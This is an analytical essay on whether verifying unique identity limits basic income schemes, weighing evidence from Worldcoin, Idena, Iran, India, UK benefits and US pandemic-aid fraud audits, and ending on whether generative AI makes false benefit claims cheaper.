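On this view, a society that plans to make large payments must first be able to verify that each recipient is a unique person, because larger payments attract more fraud, AI makes each false claim cheaper to file, and agencies rarely recover money once they have paid it.

There is decent evidence that money attracts false accounts where opening one is easy. The white paper's example is PayPal, which offered people small cash rewards for joining and then admitted in 2022 that 4.5 million of its accounts were illegitimate. But the size of a programme matters much less where the checks are good. Britain's State Pension, for example, is huge and loses almost nothing to fraud. Any figure for how many people would try to cheat a universal income of $1,000 a month is a forecast, since nobody has run one on a national scale.

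The claim about AI rests partly on evidence and partly on a forecast. AI can already generate the faces, voices and documents that some remote checks rely on. This doesn't necessarily make it easier to commit fraud successfully, because agencies can also use AI to detect it, and a fraudster may still need a stolen number and a bank account that will accept the money.

The claim about recovery is well supported for stolen and invented identities. US states got back only a small part of what fraudsters took from pandemic unemployment benefits. A basic income would differ because the payments continue, so if a real person has enrolled twice, the government can deduct the excess from later payments. It can't do this with an invented person, so the loss depends on how quickly officials find the entry. Suppose again that a false claim costs $200. At $1,000 a month, the fraudster is $800 ahead after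 the first payment, and a check even a few weeks later comes too late. If the government instead pays $1,000 a year in monthly instalments of about $83, the fraudster needs three payments to make a profit, so officials can make the fraud unprofitable by removing the entry within two months, without checking anything in advance.

The conclusion is the weakest part. Even if all three premises are true, they only support checking before payment. A new way of proving uniqueness would be needed only if existing registers couldn't be used for that check. They often can be for people like Joan, who have a birth record and years of tax returns. The case for a new system is stronger for people with no such records, and for any scheme that crosses borders.

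### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of this view is that no universal payment is possible without new identity systems, but hardly anyone states it outright. Supra (2023), a blockchain company's blog, comes closest. It says a basic income "could never become reality" if one person could use thousands of bots to take everybody's benefits. That is almost certainly true, but no government proposes to pay without any checks, and ordinary documents would stop many of the bots. Worldcoin's *Proof of Personhood (PoP)* makes a narrower claim, calling for a "highly secure and inclusive" mechanism for a global UBI, where no state keeps a list of everyone.

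The claim that identity must be secured before money is shared is false as a general rule. Alaska was paying its dividend decades before the Orb existed, and the Marshall Islands enrolled its citizens using ordinary documents. India's gas subsidy even suggests that weak identification can lead a state to share more widely, since the government subsidised everyone when it couldn't identify the poor. But the Alaskan and Marshallese payments are small, so neither shows that the same checks would protect a payment of $12,000 a year.

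The weak claim is that better identity systems would allow larger payments. Most people in this debate hold something like it, and it holds in the model under some conditions. A perfect identity check would raise the payment from $400 to $1,000 on the open register, but only from $972 to $1,000 on the closed one. A government should spend at most about $9.7 billion a year on the second improvement, which is the total paid to false entries.

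Even that assumes the new system excludes no one who is entitled. India's stricter ID checks reduced corruption, but Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. If a new system removed every false entry from the closed register but also dropped 1 percent of real people, those 3.5 million would get nothing and everyone else would get about $38 more a year.

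## The views that other limits matter more

In the model, a perfect identity check would add only $28 a year to the payment from a closed register. If real registers are that good, something other than fraud must be holding larger schemes back. Many basic income advocates blame means tests. Critics of Aadhaar, India's biometric ID, worry more about the people whom strict checks turn away. Researchers who studied one proof-of-personhood network found that its worst problems began after people had proved they were unique. Others think the main limits are money and politics. Few of these writers were responding to World's developers or the government auditors, so their arguments only partly address the identity view.

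### When nobody has to lie about income

Malcolm Torry argues in *Crime and justice* that means tests cause benefit fraud. Torry, who then ran a British group that promotes basic income, drew on research from a housing estate in Exeter. Households there hid cash earnings from the benefits office, as long as they earned less than a limit the community had agreed on. Anyone who declared small, irregular earnings could lose their benefit for weeks while officials recalculated it, so a responsible parent didn't declare them. A payment that doesn't change with earnings removes this reason to hide them. Torry concluded that fraud against a basic income would be "almost impossible". In a volume from Social Justice Ireland (2021), he wrote that a basic income would attract "no stigma, errors, or fraud".

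Recent British figures show a means-tested benefit losing more to fraud and error than Child Benefit, but by much less than Torry's main example suggested. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the tax authority, HMRC, puts fraud and error in Child Benefit at 2.0 percent of spending, or £270 million, in 2024–25. DWP estimates that it overpaid 9.5 percent of Universal Credit, which is means-tested, in the same year. That is nearly five times the Child Benefit rate. In Torry's example, means-tested Tax Credits seemed to lose about forty times as much as Child Benefit, relative to their size, but he compared an estimate of all fraud and error in Tax Credits with only the Child Benefit overpayments that HMRC could not recover.

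Most of the Child Benefit losses come from parents who don't report a change, typically that a teenager has left education or the family has moved abroad. A basic income would make the first change irrelevant, but eligibility would still depend on where people live.

Torry's organisation, later renamed the Citizen's Basic Income Trust, also considered duplicates when it commented on a Universal Credit scam. Criminals had used stolen details to open claims and take the advance loans meant to cover the wait for a first payment. A basic income would have no waiting period and so no loans to steal. Officials would only have to record ages correctly and pay each person once. The Trust argued that if the payment started automatically when a young person's Child Benefit stopped, fraud would be possible only if somebody had received two identities at birth.

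This amounts to a closed register, and the Trust is probably right about people who are on one from childhood. The argument doesn't cover adults who arrive from abroad or relatives who keep collecting after a death. A thief could still redirect a real person's money.

Iran has tried something close to this with a whole population. *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019) describes how the government decided to raise fuel and food prices and compensate people in cash. It first sorted households by income, but so many objected to their classification that it paid everyone the same amount, about $45 a month each from December 2010. The economist Jahangir Amuzegar reported in the energy newsletter MEES (2013) that a new government had found 77,000 more recipients than the population of 77 million. Officials suspected that forged identity cards, Afghan refugees and Iranians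 living abroad accounted for the excess.

The excess understates the number of false entries, because some real Iranians had never signed up. Amuzegar also reported that "phantom" recipients had collected 56 trillion rials over the three years, enough to pay about 3.4 million people, or 4.4 percent of the list. Financial Tribune's *2m Lack ID Cards* later reported official figures that 3 percent of claimants were dead and that relatives were using their cards. The new government disliked the scheme it had inherited and had some reason to make it look bad. Still, the figures suggest that a universal payment relying on ordinary documents lost about 3 or 4 percent to false entries. That is more than Torry's "almost impossible" implies and far less than the open register loses in the model.

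People who put identity first can reply that universality and identification solve different problems. *Universal Basic Income*, a chapter of the Government of India's Economic Survey for 2016–17, makes this case while being sympathetic to basic income. It says that Aadhaar was designed to solve the identification problem but could not solve the targeting problem on its own. Paying everyone would remove the need to target. The chapter also cites research that India's food programme leaked less where it covered more people. But it still relies on Aadhaar-linked bank accounts to deliver the money, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that it treats Aadhaar and bank accounts for all as prerequisites. It then advises leaving out the richest quarter of the population, which would bring back some of the questions that universality was supposed to remove.

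The writer Scott Santens has defended both a scheme with no application and one with a demanding application. In *The Universality Argument for Basic Income*, he says that a national basic income would need no form because the money would simply arrive. In *Proof of Humanity and the Universal Basic Income Coin*, he recommends a global cryptocurrency scheme in which applicants submit a photograph and a video, find a verified member to vouch for them, and put down a refundable deposit. At the prices he gives, the deposit was about $540 and the coins brought in about $1,050 a year.

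The $540 deposit is meant to deter people from opening several accounts. Anyone who successfully challenges an application wins the deposit, so a cheat who is caught half the time loses an average of $270 per attempt. An honest applicant who can't raise the money may never enrol, although Santens mentions a crowdfunding option. When he wrote, someone who wanted his deposit was challenging his own renewal. The global scheme needs deposits and challenges because it has no civil register to start from.

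### The people whom a check turns away

The economists Reetika Khera and Jean Drèze are among the best-known critics of using Aadhaar in welfare. They think the harm to entitled people who lose food rations and pensions outweighs the fraud that biometric checks prevent. They also doubt that false identities were the main problem, since a fingerprint scan doesn't stop a ration dealer from short-changing a real customer.

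Some official evidence supports these views. The Government of India cites estimates that the share of subsidised grain leaking from the food programme fell from 54 percent in 2004 to about 35 percent in 2011. India issued its first Aadhaar number only in 2010, so biometrics can't explain much of that fall. A 2016 survey by Drèze and colleagues, which the government also cites, found that households in six states were receiving 92 percent of the grain they were entitled to.

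Santens makes the general moral argument that paying a billionaire $15,000 he doesn't need wastes $15,000, whereas refusing a single mother can lead to eviction or worse. In the model's terms, he thinks w, the number of leaked dollars that do as much harm as one dollar wrongly refused, is far above 1. He adds that universal programmes miss fewer people, citing a review in which 38 poverty-targeted schemes missed between 44 and 97 percent of the people they were meant to reach, while Mongolia's universal child benefit missed 2 percent.

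This is a strong case against means tests, but it applies less well to identity checks. The billionaire can collect only once, whereas a gang with 10,000 invented people would collect $150 million a year and, on an open register, could invent more. Because that loss can grow without limit, a scheme needs some defence against it however high w is.

A reasonable check can hurt the wrong people, as a recent British case shows. In August 2025 HMRC expanded a pilot that used airline data to find parents who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit. It opened 23,794 enquiries, immediately stopping each family's payments and asking for proof of residence. The National Audit Office estimated that only 38 percent of the cases were ineligible. Another 59 percent were either eligible or dropped after a check of payroll records. Some people appeared never to have returned because they had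 flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Dublin and over the land border. Many people had to answer more than 70 questions in a 14-page letter.

HMRC's defenders can blame bad administration for this, but that may not be the whole explanation. In a pilot, HMRC checked payroll records before stopping payments, but it later dropped that step because temporary staff found it too complicated. It has since restored the check and now gives families a month to respond before suspending payments. The National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep using such data, and the first round saved an estimated £60 million. Yet even in the pilot, where experienced staff did the work, 46 percent of the cases investigated turned out to be eligible or were dropped after the payroll check. Both rounds tested residence rather than identity, though the effect on a family whose payments stop is much the same.

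Karshenas and Tabatabai report that Iran's government removed about 5 million people from the cash list under vague income rules and had to restore 1.5 million of them. In 2016 it removed 840,000 and restored 60 percent. Its identity rule may have been no more accurate. According to the Financial Tribune, nearly two million people risked removal because they had no national ID card. Relatives who held a dead claimant's card could presumably keep collecting unless officials required the cardholder to appear in person.

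### A real person with somebody else in charge

Suppose Joan, the bookkeeper, passes every check and then sells a stranger her account password for a few dollars. The register is still accurate, since Joan is alive and enrolled only once, but the stranger collects the payment.

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found this on a large scale in Idena, a cryptocurrency network that promised each person one vote and one reward. Members proved they were human by all solving picture puzzles at the same scheduled time, so hardly anyone could take the test for several accounts. From August 2019 to May 2022, bots failed to create fake accounts. But "puppeteers" paid people to take the test and kept the secret keys to their accounts, until 23 operators controlled at least 40 percent of all accounts.

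Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that keeping out bots is different from keeping out humans who act like bots on someone's instructions. This is the most direct challenge to the identity view, because they accept that uniqueness can be proved but deny that this is enough. An audit of Idena for duplicates would have found very few. Two of the colleagues, Nikulin and Berman, hold Idena tokens, and Nikulin founded Idena, so they had little to gain from exaggerating its failure. However, Idena had by then moved to a different design, which the failure helped to justify.

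People can also lose control of their payments without anyone else using their password. Iran paid each family's entire allowance to the head of the household, and Amuzegar complained in MEES that wives and children had no say over their shares. The Government of India wanted to pay individuals partly for this reason, but its list of arguments against a basic income included the concern that men might control the spending anyway.

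World's developers have not really answered this objection. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, described a black market in 2023 where people in Cambodia, Nigeria and elsewhere signed up for World accounts and handed them to buyers, many in China. The original owners could not get their accounts back. White quotes the project acknowledging that "innovative ideas in mechanism design" will be needed.

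Idena discouraged people from buying accounts by locking away a fifth of each member's rewards. Withdrawing that money cancelled the account's verified status, so a seller could take the buyer's cash, withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with a worthless account. But puppeteers could still hire the owners. A government has more options, such as paying only into a bank account in the recipient's own name and prosecuting people who collect other people's cards. Those options depend more on courts and banks than on better proof of uniqueness.

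### Money, ownership and political will

In Iran, fraud also appears to have caused only a small part of the budget shortfall. According to Amuzegar, the cash payments cost 35 trillion rials a month by late 2013, while the higher prices meant to fund them brought in at most 18 trillion. If phantom recipients really took 56 trillion rials over three years, they cost about 1.6 trillion a month, and removing all of them would have closed roughly 9 percent of the shortfall.

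The rest came from choices that had nothing to do with identity. Karshenas and Tabatabai calculate that the law implied a payment of about $17 a month, but the government paid $45 because it wanted public support for drastic price rises. Parliament and the president fought over the pace of reform, sanctions damaged the economy, and inflation wiped out most of the payment's value. Karshenas and Tabatabai also credit political will for the smooth start, when households across a country of some 80 million people began receiving regular deposits. Despite the phantom recipients, the scheme was still running eight years later because it was popular and politicians were afraid to end it.

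The Government of India, which relied on Aadhaar for delivery, also named cost and politics rather than identity as the two big challenges for a basic income. It put the cost at 4 to 5 percent of GDP and thought it would be difficult to wind down existing programmes to pay for it.

The amount available to share depends on who owns what. White points out that World reserved 25 percent of its tokens for insiders. Members received 25 tokens for joining and could then claim one a week, which at the price she gives came to about $120 a year. That would not have been enough to live on even if every iris scan had been perfect.

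Proposals for AI wealth funds tend to focus on which companies should contribute and who should own the shares. In 2021 Sam Altman, who helped to found World, proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay every adult citizen in cash and company stock, but he did not explain how the government would verify recipients' identities. Such omissions are weak evidence that verification is easy. Paying every citizen requires a reliable list of citizens, and a country with good records can reasonably leave the details to administrators.

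The best argument from those who think identity fraud limits redistribution is that doubling the fund in the model's open register added nothing to what real people received, so money can't be the only limit on such a scheme. But Iran's register was much more like the model's closed one, when the payment to an average household was worth two-thirds of the minimum wage. The argument therefore applies mainly to schemes that must enrol people from scratch, as World does, or that pay strangers who apply.

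### Where the camps expect different facts

People who think identity is the main limit should expect stolen, invented and duplicate identities to account for much of what past programmes lost, especially where agencies paid quickly on application. Torry and Santens should expect most of the losses to come from real people who misreported their work or income. Khera and Drèze would expect dealers and officials to be responsible. Someone who thinks funding is the main limit can accept any of these answers, provided the losses were small relative to the budget. Puppeteering would barely appear in the accounts, because the agency has paid a real and eligible person. US pandemic aid is a good test because it combined fast payment with conditions that were easy to lie about.

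These camps differ over what AI changes. If AI favours attackers, the identity camp should be able to show that more false claims are being paid, not only that more are being submitted. Universality advocates would expect little change where there is no application to fake, although thieves might target existing recipients' accounts. Critics of strict ID have reason to fear that agencies will respond to AI by adding checks, which could increase exclusion whether or not fraud rises. The puppeteers on Idena did not need AI. For the funding camp, AI's effect on fraud matters only if losses become large enough to threaten the budget.

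Defenders of strict ID predict that wrongful refusals will fall as staff gain experience and agencies offer other ways to prove identity. Khera and Drèze would expect refusals to persist, and to do the most harm to people who can least afford a missed payment. Basic income advocates expect most exclusion to disappear once the means test is removed. The Government of India was less sure, and warned in a footnote that authentication errors could create a new form of exclusion under a basic income. The closest test of whether strict ID can avoid exclusion comes from Jharkhand, where researchers measured both leakage and lost benefits.

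The last disagreement is over whether proving uniqueness protects the recipient. World's developers need it to, at least once people can no longer sell their accounts. Torry and Santens seem to assume it does, since they treat the person who is paid as the person who decides how to spend the money. Ohlhaver and colleagues predict that middlemen will gather accounts wherever people will give up control for less than the payment is worth. A bigger payment could make recipients more or less secure, because it gives them more reason to guard their accounts and everyone else more reason to get hold of those accounts.

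## Did pandemic losses come from false identities or from the conditions attached?

In 2020 and 2021 the US government sent out more than $2 trillion in pandemic aid through three sets of programmes. Workers had to apply for unemployment benefits and businesses had to apply for loans and grants, but most households got the first stimulus payment automatically because the government already had their details. Auditors have since examined all three, so their findings can be used to test whether the losses came mainly from false identities, as the identity camp would expect, or from real people lying about their work and income, as Torry and Santens would expect.

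### How auditors counted the losses

GAO estimated that fraud took 11 to 15 percent of unemployment benefits, or $100 billion to $135 billion. It reviewed a sample of payments, matched it against other federal databases and used statistical modelling to fill the gaps, so the estimate includes fraud that no state detected. The Labor Department objected to the sampling and said the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). GAO stood by its range but accepted that nobody will ever know the full amount with certainty.

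The latest official figure for theft is lower. *Inspector General Anthony D’Esposito Testifies Before House Ways & Means* (2026), a March press release from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, reports that at least $191 billion of more than $888 billion in benefits may have been improper. Fraudsters stole more than $76 billion, or about 8.6 percent of the total, according to the release. GAO reported the same fraud rate for regular unemployment insurance in the year to June 2021, which suggests that the inspector general applied the regular programme's rate to all benefits. If so, the $76 billion figure is probably too low, since the emergency programmes had weaker checks.

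The Small Business Administration's inspector general used 11 indicators of possible fraud to flag more than $200 billion in small business aid, at least 17 percent of the total. The agency itself estimated likely fraud in the same programmes at about $36 billion.

The stimulus figures come from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Implementation of Economic Impact Payments* (2021). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, began sending payments of up to $1,200 per adult and $500 per child only 14 days after the law passed. It relied mainly on tax returns for 2019 or 2018, and used benefit records for many pensioners and veterans who don't file returns. By the end of 2020 it had made 168.2 million payments worth $280 billion. Auditors flagged nearly $5.5 billion of this as paid to potentially ineligible people.

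| Programme | How people got paid | Total paid | Reported loss | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Application | $888bn | $100–135bn | 11–15% | Estimated fraud, detected or not |
| Business aid (inspector general) | Application | About $1.2tn | Over $200bn | At least 17% | Money with signs of possible fraud |
| Business aid (the agency) | Application | About $1.2tn | About $36bn | About 3% | Likely fraud |
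| First stimulus payments | Mostly automatic | $280bn | $5.5bn | 2% | Payments that seemed to break the rules, whether or not anyone lied |

The shares in the table measure different things, so they don't show that applications lose six or seven times as much as automatic payments. GAO estimated all fraud. The inspector general for business aid counted warning signs, some of which have innocent explanations. The stimulus auditors counted violations of the rules, many of which were the IRS's own errors and involved no fraud.

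Even within one programme, estimates of fraud depend heavily on the measure used. By mid-2022, states had formally established $4.3 billion in unemployment fraud. Federal auditors had flagged about $45 billion as suspicious, and GAO's rough minimum, based on the regular programme's fraud rate, was $60 billion. GAO warned against adding such figures. Proven cases leave out fraud that nobody had time to investigate, while flags include some honest claimants and miss kinds of fraud that nobody has thought to look for.

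The largest part of the suspicious $45 billion, about $29 billion, was flagged because it went to Social Security numbers that appeared on claims in more than one state. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) describes a test of this flag, in which auditors asked ten state and territorial agencies about 181 of these claimants, who had received $1.6 million. The agencies confirmed 25 percent of the money as fraudulent. Three of them found no fraud, and without those three the share rises to 34 percent. The auditors did not check whether the agencies had decided correctly, and the sample came from places with unusually high flagged payments per claimant, so 25 percent is not a reliable estimate for the whole $29 billion. Still, the audit shows that a flagged total can be four or five times the confirmed total, as it is for business aid.

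The payments also differed in size. A stimulus payment was a single sum, usually $1,200 for one adult. From late March to the end of July 2020, unemployment claimants received a federal supplement of $600 a week on top of their ordinary benefit. In the model, a larger payment needs a stronger check, so some of the gap between the programmes would have appeared even if both had required applications.

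### Payments to the dead

The stimulus figure is the smallest of the three, but it still overstates the problem. Of the $5.5 billion, $3.5 billion went to people whom IRS records listed as dead. But about $1.6 billion of that went to married couples with one surviving spouse. Those payments averaged roughly $2,400, the full amount for a couple, so around half of the money probably belonged to the survivor. Also, 38 percent of the payments to the dead were for people who had died in 2020, and Congress decided that December that they qualified for the tax credit.

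Most of the remaining $2 billion went to dependants, such as students whom a parent had also listed on a tax return. About 61,000 duplicate payments went to people whom both the IRS and a US territory had paid, and about 47,000 went to people who had married or separated between tax returns. Together these came to $161 million, less than 0.1 percent of the total. The auditors separately found an estimated $44 million in payments for children who appeared on more than one return, including a child whose number appeared on 21 returns.

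Deliberate fraud appears to have been even smaller. By November 2020 the IRS had flagged 457,325 suspicious returns linked to the payments and confirmed 38,273 as fraudulent. If each had sought $1,200, the total would have been about $46 million.

These numbers are good evidence that paying from a list avoids most opportunistic fraud. They are less informative about false identities already on the list. The auditors compared IRS records with other official records, so an invented person with a convincing 2018 tax return would have looked like any other taxpayer.

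The flagged unemployment payments had a very different pattern. Straight Arrow News' *$45.6 billion in COVID-19 unemployment payments identified potentially fraudulent* reports the inspector general's finding that dead people's numbers accounted for only $139 million, or 0.3 percent, compared with $16.3 billion for suspicious email accounts. Errors in a list come mainly from failing to update it, while a system that takes applications depends much more on checking who is applying.

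### Stolen names and invented earnings

The Labor Department distinguishes identity fraud from eligibility fraud, in which an unqualified person knowingly gives false information to get benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Fraud*. No official estimate appears to split the national losses between the two, but two states come close to splitting their own, with nearly opposite results.

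In Michigan, real people who lied seem to have taken about twice as much as impostors. The accounting firm Deloitte estimated that the state paid $2.7–2.8 billion on likely impostor claims and $5.6–5.7 billion on claims by real people who appeared to misrepresent their eligibility (State of Michigan, *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti fraud measures to protect unemployed workers*, 2021).

Illinois blamed impostors for more of its losses. Its unemployment agency reported $5.24 billion in overpayments over three financial years, according to the Illinois Auditor General's *Performance Audit of the IDES Unemployment Insurance Programs* (2023). Capitol News Illinois reported that identity theft made up about $511 million of the $2 billion overpaid in the regular system and $2.3 billion of the $3.2 billion overpaid in the emergency programme for self-employed workers. Together, these were a little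 over half of all overpayments. Identity theft's share of the fraud must be higher, because the other overpayments include honest mistakes.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Deloitte examined samples of claims for signs of fraud but, as GAO pointed out, did not estimate what share of the suspicious payments were actually fraudulent. Deloitte may therefore have counted too many claimants as liars, since a self-employed person with poor paperwork can look much like a dishonest one. Illinois counted overpayments that its agency had reported. This may overstate the role of impersonation, because stolen identities often come to light when the victim complains, and an invented business has no such victim.

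The results of the 2025 audit of multistate claimants are closer to those from Illinois. Only 13 percent of the confirmed fraud, by value, involved claimants whom the agencies had caught filing in several states. The remaining 87 percent fell under "other" reasons, which included identity fraud and bank account fraud. However, the 87 percent figure comes from just 40 claimants, and the auditors did not break it down by reason.

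Impostors probably took at least a third of the money lost to unemployment fraud, and well over half in some states. A third of GAO's lower estimate would be $33 billion, which is too much to treat identity fraud as a side issue, as some basic income advocates do. But if Michigan's figures are even roughly right, a perfect identity check would not have stopped billions of dollars in false claims by people using their own identities in that state alone.

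### A job loss that nobody could check

Most of the losses came from one programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which covered people whom regular unemployment insurance leaves out, such as freelancers and the self-employed. Joan, the bookkeeper who lost her clients, would have been a typical applicant. California officials attributed 95 percent of the state's $11 billion in confirmed unemployment fraud to PUA, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Data Continue to Amaze*. In Illinois, regular claims involved about 2.5 times as much money as PUA claims, yet PUA lost more than four times as much to identity theft, making its loss per dollar about 11 times as high.

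Weidinger and Simon (2024) explain convincingly in *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* that a thief with a stolen Social Security number also needs an employer to back up a regular unemployment claim. The claimant says who employed them, and the agency can ask that employer about their wages and why they left. Weidinger and Simon report that in the two years before the pandemic, fraud was part of a category that made up less than 3 percent of improper payments. The usual causes were that claimants didn't report earnings or weren't available for work.

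Joan has no employer the state could ask about her claim. The law let PUA applicants certify their own eligibility. At first it required no proof of past income, and it didn't require states to verify identity until early 2021. Anyone with a name and a Social Security number could say that the pandemic had ended their work, and states had no wage record to compare with the claim.

This makes it harder to blame the losses on identity or conditions alone. In the regular system, a condition that the agency could verify with an employer also helped keep out impostors, although nobody designed it as an identity check. In PUA, the agency could not verify the condition, so it gave real people a reason to lie and did nothing to stop identity thieves. Removing it would have eliminated the lies about lost work, but the thieves could still have applied.

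A universal payment that anyone could apply for would have the same weakness unless other evidence, such as a tax or birth record, replaced the employer's.

States could also have compared their lists of claims. In May 2020, the Labor Department strongly recommended that they use a shared system to find claims in different states with the same details, which is effectively deduplication. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, California and Florida had not adopted this check, and Texas had trouble exchanging the data. A large state that stays out makes the system less effective for the others, because they can't see its claims.

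PUA made matters worse by allowing claims for earlier weeks, so a successful applicant might receive months of money at once. The Illinois auditors found 158,054 PUA claimants who had received a single payment of $10,000 or more within 30 days of applying, for a total of more than $2.3 billion. Many of them may have been genuine. But in the model, finding false claims sooner stops helping once the first payment is that large, because a fraudster who has collected $10,000 has little reason to care whether officials find the claim two months later.

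The best-known figure for PUA, the Labor Department's improper payment rate of 35.9 percent, does not show how much of this was fraud. The American Enterprise Institute notes that the rate includes 17.0 percent in known overpayments and 17.4 percent that reviewers could not confirm as valid, partly because documents were missing. That second group could include both real freelancers who had not kept their invoices and fraudsters who never had any. According to MeriTalk, the department said that the rate should not "be considered a fraud estimate".

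Criminals did not need generative AI to commit this fraud. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) closed in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Criminals used personal details that other people had already stolen, and by May 2020 the Secret Service was warning of an international ring. Some also had help from insiders, and the suspects in Michigan included five employees or contract workers of the unemployment agency. AI may since have made false claims easier to produce or more convincing.

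### When the government pays without being asked

A government can pay the wrong people even when it pays from its own records, as it did with the first stimulus payments. A smaller round in January 2025 went much worse than those did. The IRS sent $2.4 billion to taxpayers who, according to its records, had qualified for a pandemic credit of up to $1,400 and never claimed it. Auditors found that nearly 301,000 of the 1.2 million payments (25 percent), worth $448 million (19 percent of the total), had gone to people who weren't eligible.

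These recipients had not asked for the money, and the auditors' summary does not attribute the errors to false identities. The error rate was probably high partly because the IRS had already paid most eligible people, either automatically or through their tax returns. Some of the people left had overlooked the credit, but others had presumably left it off their returns because they knew they didn't qualify. A list that is accurate for the whole population can be much less accurate for the small group that remains after everyone else has been paid.

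Even so, the payments may have been worthwhile. About $1.95 billion reached people who were entitled to it and had only a few months left to claim it. If none of them would have claimed on their own, cancelling the payments to avoid the $448 million in errors would make sense only if w, the weight on wrongly refused dollars, were below 0.23. The threshold would be higher if many of them would have claimed anyway, and lower if the IRS recovered much of the $448 million.

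An automatic payment also misses people who aren't in the records. In 2020 the Treasury and the IRS wrote to about 9 million people who didn't have to file a tax return but might qualify for the first stimulus payment. The IRS also built a simple online form, and by late November it had accepted 8.5 million returns submitted that way. So even this mostly automatic scheme needed a large application route for people with few records, and a false identity would have been easiest to enter there. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration left the question of how many eligible people never received the money to a later review.

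Other people went unpaid even though they were in the records. The original law generally excluded couples who filed jointly if either spouse lacked a valid Social Security number, unless one of them was in the military. Congress relaxed that rule in December 2020. The IRS also tried to withhold payments from prisoners until a federal court stopped it. When the government began blocking payments to the dead in May 2020, it also blocked the living spouse's half of some couples' payments. The IRS fixed its software in late September, four months later, and then issued about 225,000 payments to correct the error.

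The IRS has become better at recording deaths. Auditors checked nearly 6.9 million accounts that it had marked as belonging to dead taxpayers between 2022 and 2024 and found 99.8 percent correct, but more than 13,500 people were locked out of their accounts with no date of death on file. Nearly 31,000 accounts belonging to people who had died in 2022 remained open. If the government paid a basic income of $12,000 a year to each of those open accounts, it would lose about $370 million, less than 0.01 percent of the $4.2 trillion needed to pay 350 million people. A living person wrongly marked as dead could lose the whole $12,000.

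### How much came back

States have recovered very little of the stolen unemployment money. By March 2023, they had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion, according to GAO. That is 23 percent of the fraud they had identified, but only about 1 percent of the fraud GAO thinks took place. Additional money has come in through the courts. By March 2026, federal investigators had helped convict 1,800 people and reported $2.2 billion in "monetary accomplishments". That total includes court-ordered restitution, which criminals don't always pay, as well as forfeitures and recoveries.

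A state's recovery rate can be misleading, because a state can raise it by identifying fewer overpayments. Colorado recovered only 2 percent of the PUA overpayments it had identified, while California recovered 18 percent. But the American Enterprise Institute points out that California had reported just $43 million in such overpayments, despite confirming $11 billion in unemployment fraud. Colorado had identified 55 times as much in PUA overpayments as California and recovered seven times as much.

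States also had little reason to pursue the money, because they paid for the staff to do it and whatever they recovered went back to the federal government. Republicans in Congress proposed letting states keep 25 percent, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). Some of the stolen money may never have been spent. The inspector general testified in 2026 that $912 million tied to potential fraud was still in prepaid debit card accounts across 21 states.

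Mistaken stimulus payments were easier to recover when nobody was trying to keep them. Banks rejected, or the postal service returned, $872 million in payments to dead people, about a quarter of the total sent to them. Asking people to return the money recovered much less, only about $80 million of all the flagged payments by October 2020. Of the roughly 1.8 million payments involving dependants, 872 came back.

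### What changed after the losses

Washington State and Maine froze new unemployment applications in 2020 while they investigated false claims, and California stopped taking them for two weeks that September. These pauses are probably the clearest sign that fraud was a binding constraint during the pandemic. The money was available, but the states could not safely give it to strangers who applied. Fraud limited how quickly states could pay, while Congress remained willing to fund the benefits and renewed Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) twice.

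Illinois had made the opposite choice, suspending some routine identity checks from March 2020 because they slowed the system so badly that people couldn't file claims. The Illinois Auditor General calls prompt payment and fraud prevention "competing concepts", but for some claimants Illinois managed neither. Paying before checking shifted the delay to people whose payments were stolen, who waited an average of 198 days for replacements in the regular programme and 445 days in PUA.

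Tighter checks seem to have reduced fraud. In Michigan, likely impostor fraud fell from 9.7 percent of payments between March and October 2020 to 0.46 percent over the following year, and likely misrepresentation fell from 20.1 to 0.11 percent, WGVU News (2021) reported. The improvement may be overstated, because the combined rate of 0.57 percent was well below Michigan's pre-pandemic average of 2.01 percent and the state had an incentive to advertise its success. But if the direction is right, most of the loss was avoidable with fairly ordinary tools, such as comparing claims with other states' data and using software to flag odd ones. The reported figures don't show how many genuine claimants gave up or waited longer because of the new checks.

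It is harder to find evidence that the fraud made Americans less willing to support later payments. Haaland and Olden's experiment suggests that fraud could have this effect, but no published poll seems to have measured whether news of the pandemic losses turned voters against new transfers.

Congress at first kept supporting emergency payments despite the fraud, which was well known by December 2020. Lawmakers responded by requiring PUA applicants to document their past work, but the same law extended the programme and sent out another round of stimulus payments. A third round of up to $1,400 followed in March 2021. Twenty-four states left at least one of the emergency unemployment programmes early, but this is weak evidence of a reaction to fraud because many of their governors said they were worried about labour shortages.

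By 2023, the political argument had become harsher. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that year, the Republican committee chairman Jason Smith called the unemployment losses "the greatest theft of taxpayer dollars in American history". Critics also used the losses to argue against covering the self-employed again. The American Enterprise Institute's *Despite Staggering Improper Payments* (2023) complains that the Labor Department's report on PUA, which found the 35.9 percent improper payment rate, also called for reviving the programme.

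## Has AI made false claims cheaper faster than it has made checking better?

Criminals stole pandemic benefits without generative AI, so those losses can't show whether AI lowers k, the cost of a false claim. US federal student aid is a better test because fraudsters attacked it both before and after AI tools became common, and colleges have since tightened their checks. The programme is also claims-based and pays out more than $100 billion a year, according to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress, No. 92* (2026). Many recipients study online and may never meet a member of staff.

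### The costs that fall and the costs that don't

Generative AI can fill in forms and forge the documents, faces and voices that remote checks rely on. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) reports that software can submit a student aid application within seconds, while a person might have needed 20 to 30 minutes. At $15 an hour, that saves $5 to $7.50 in wages per application.

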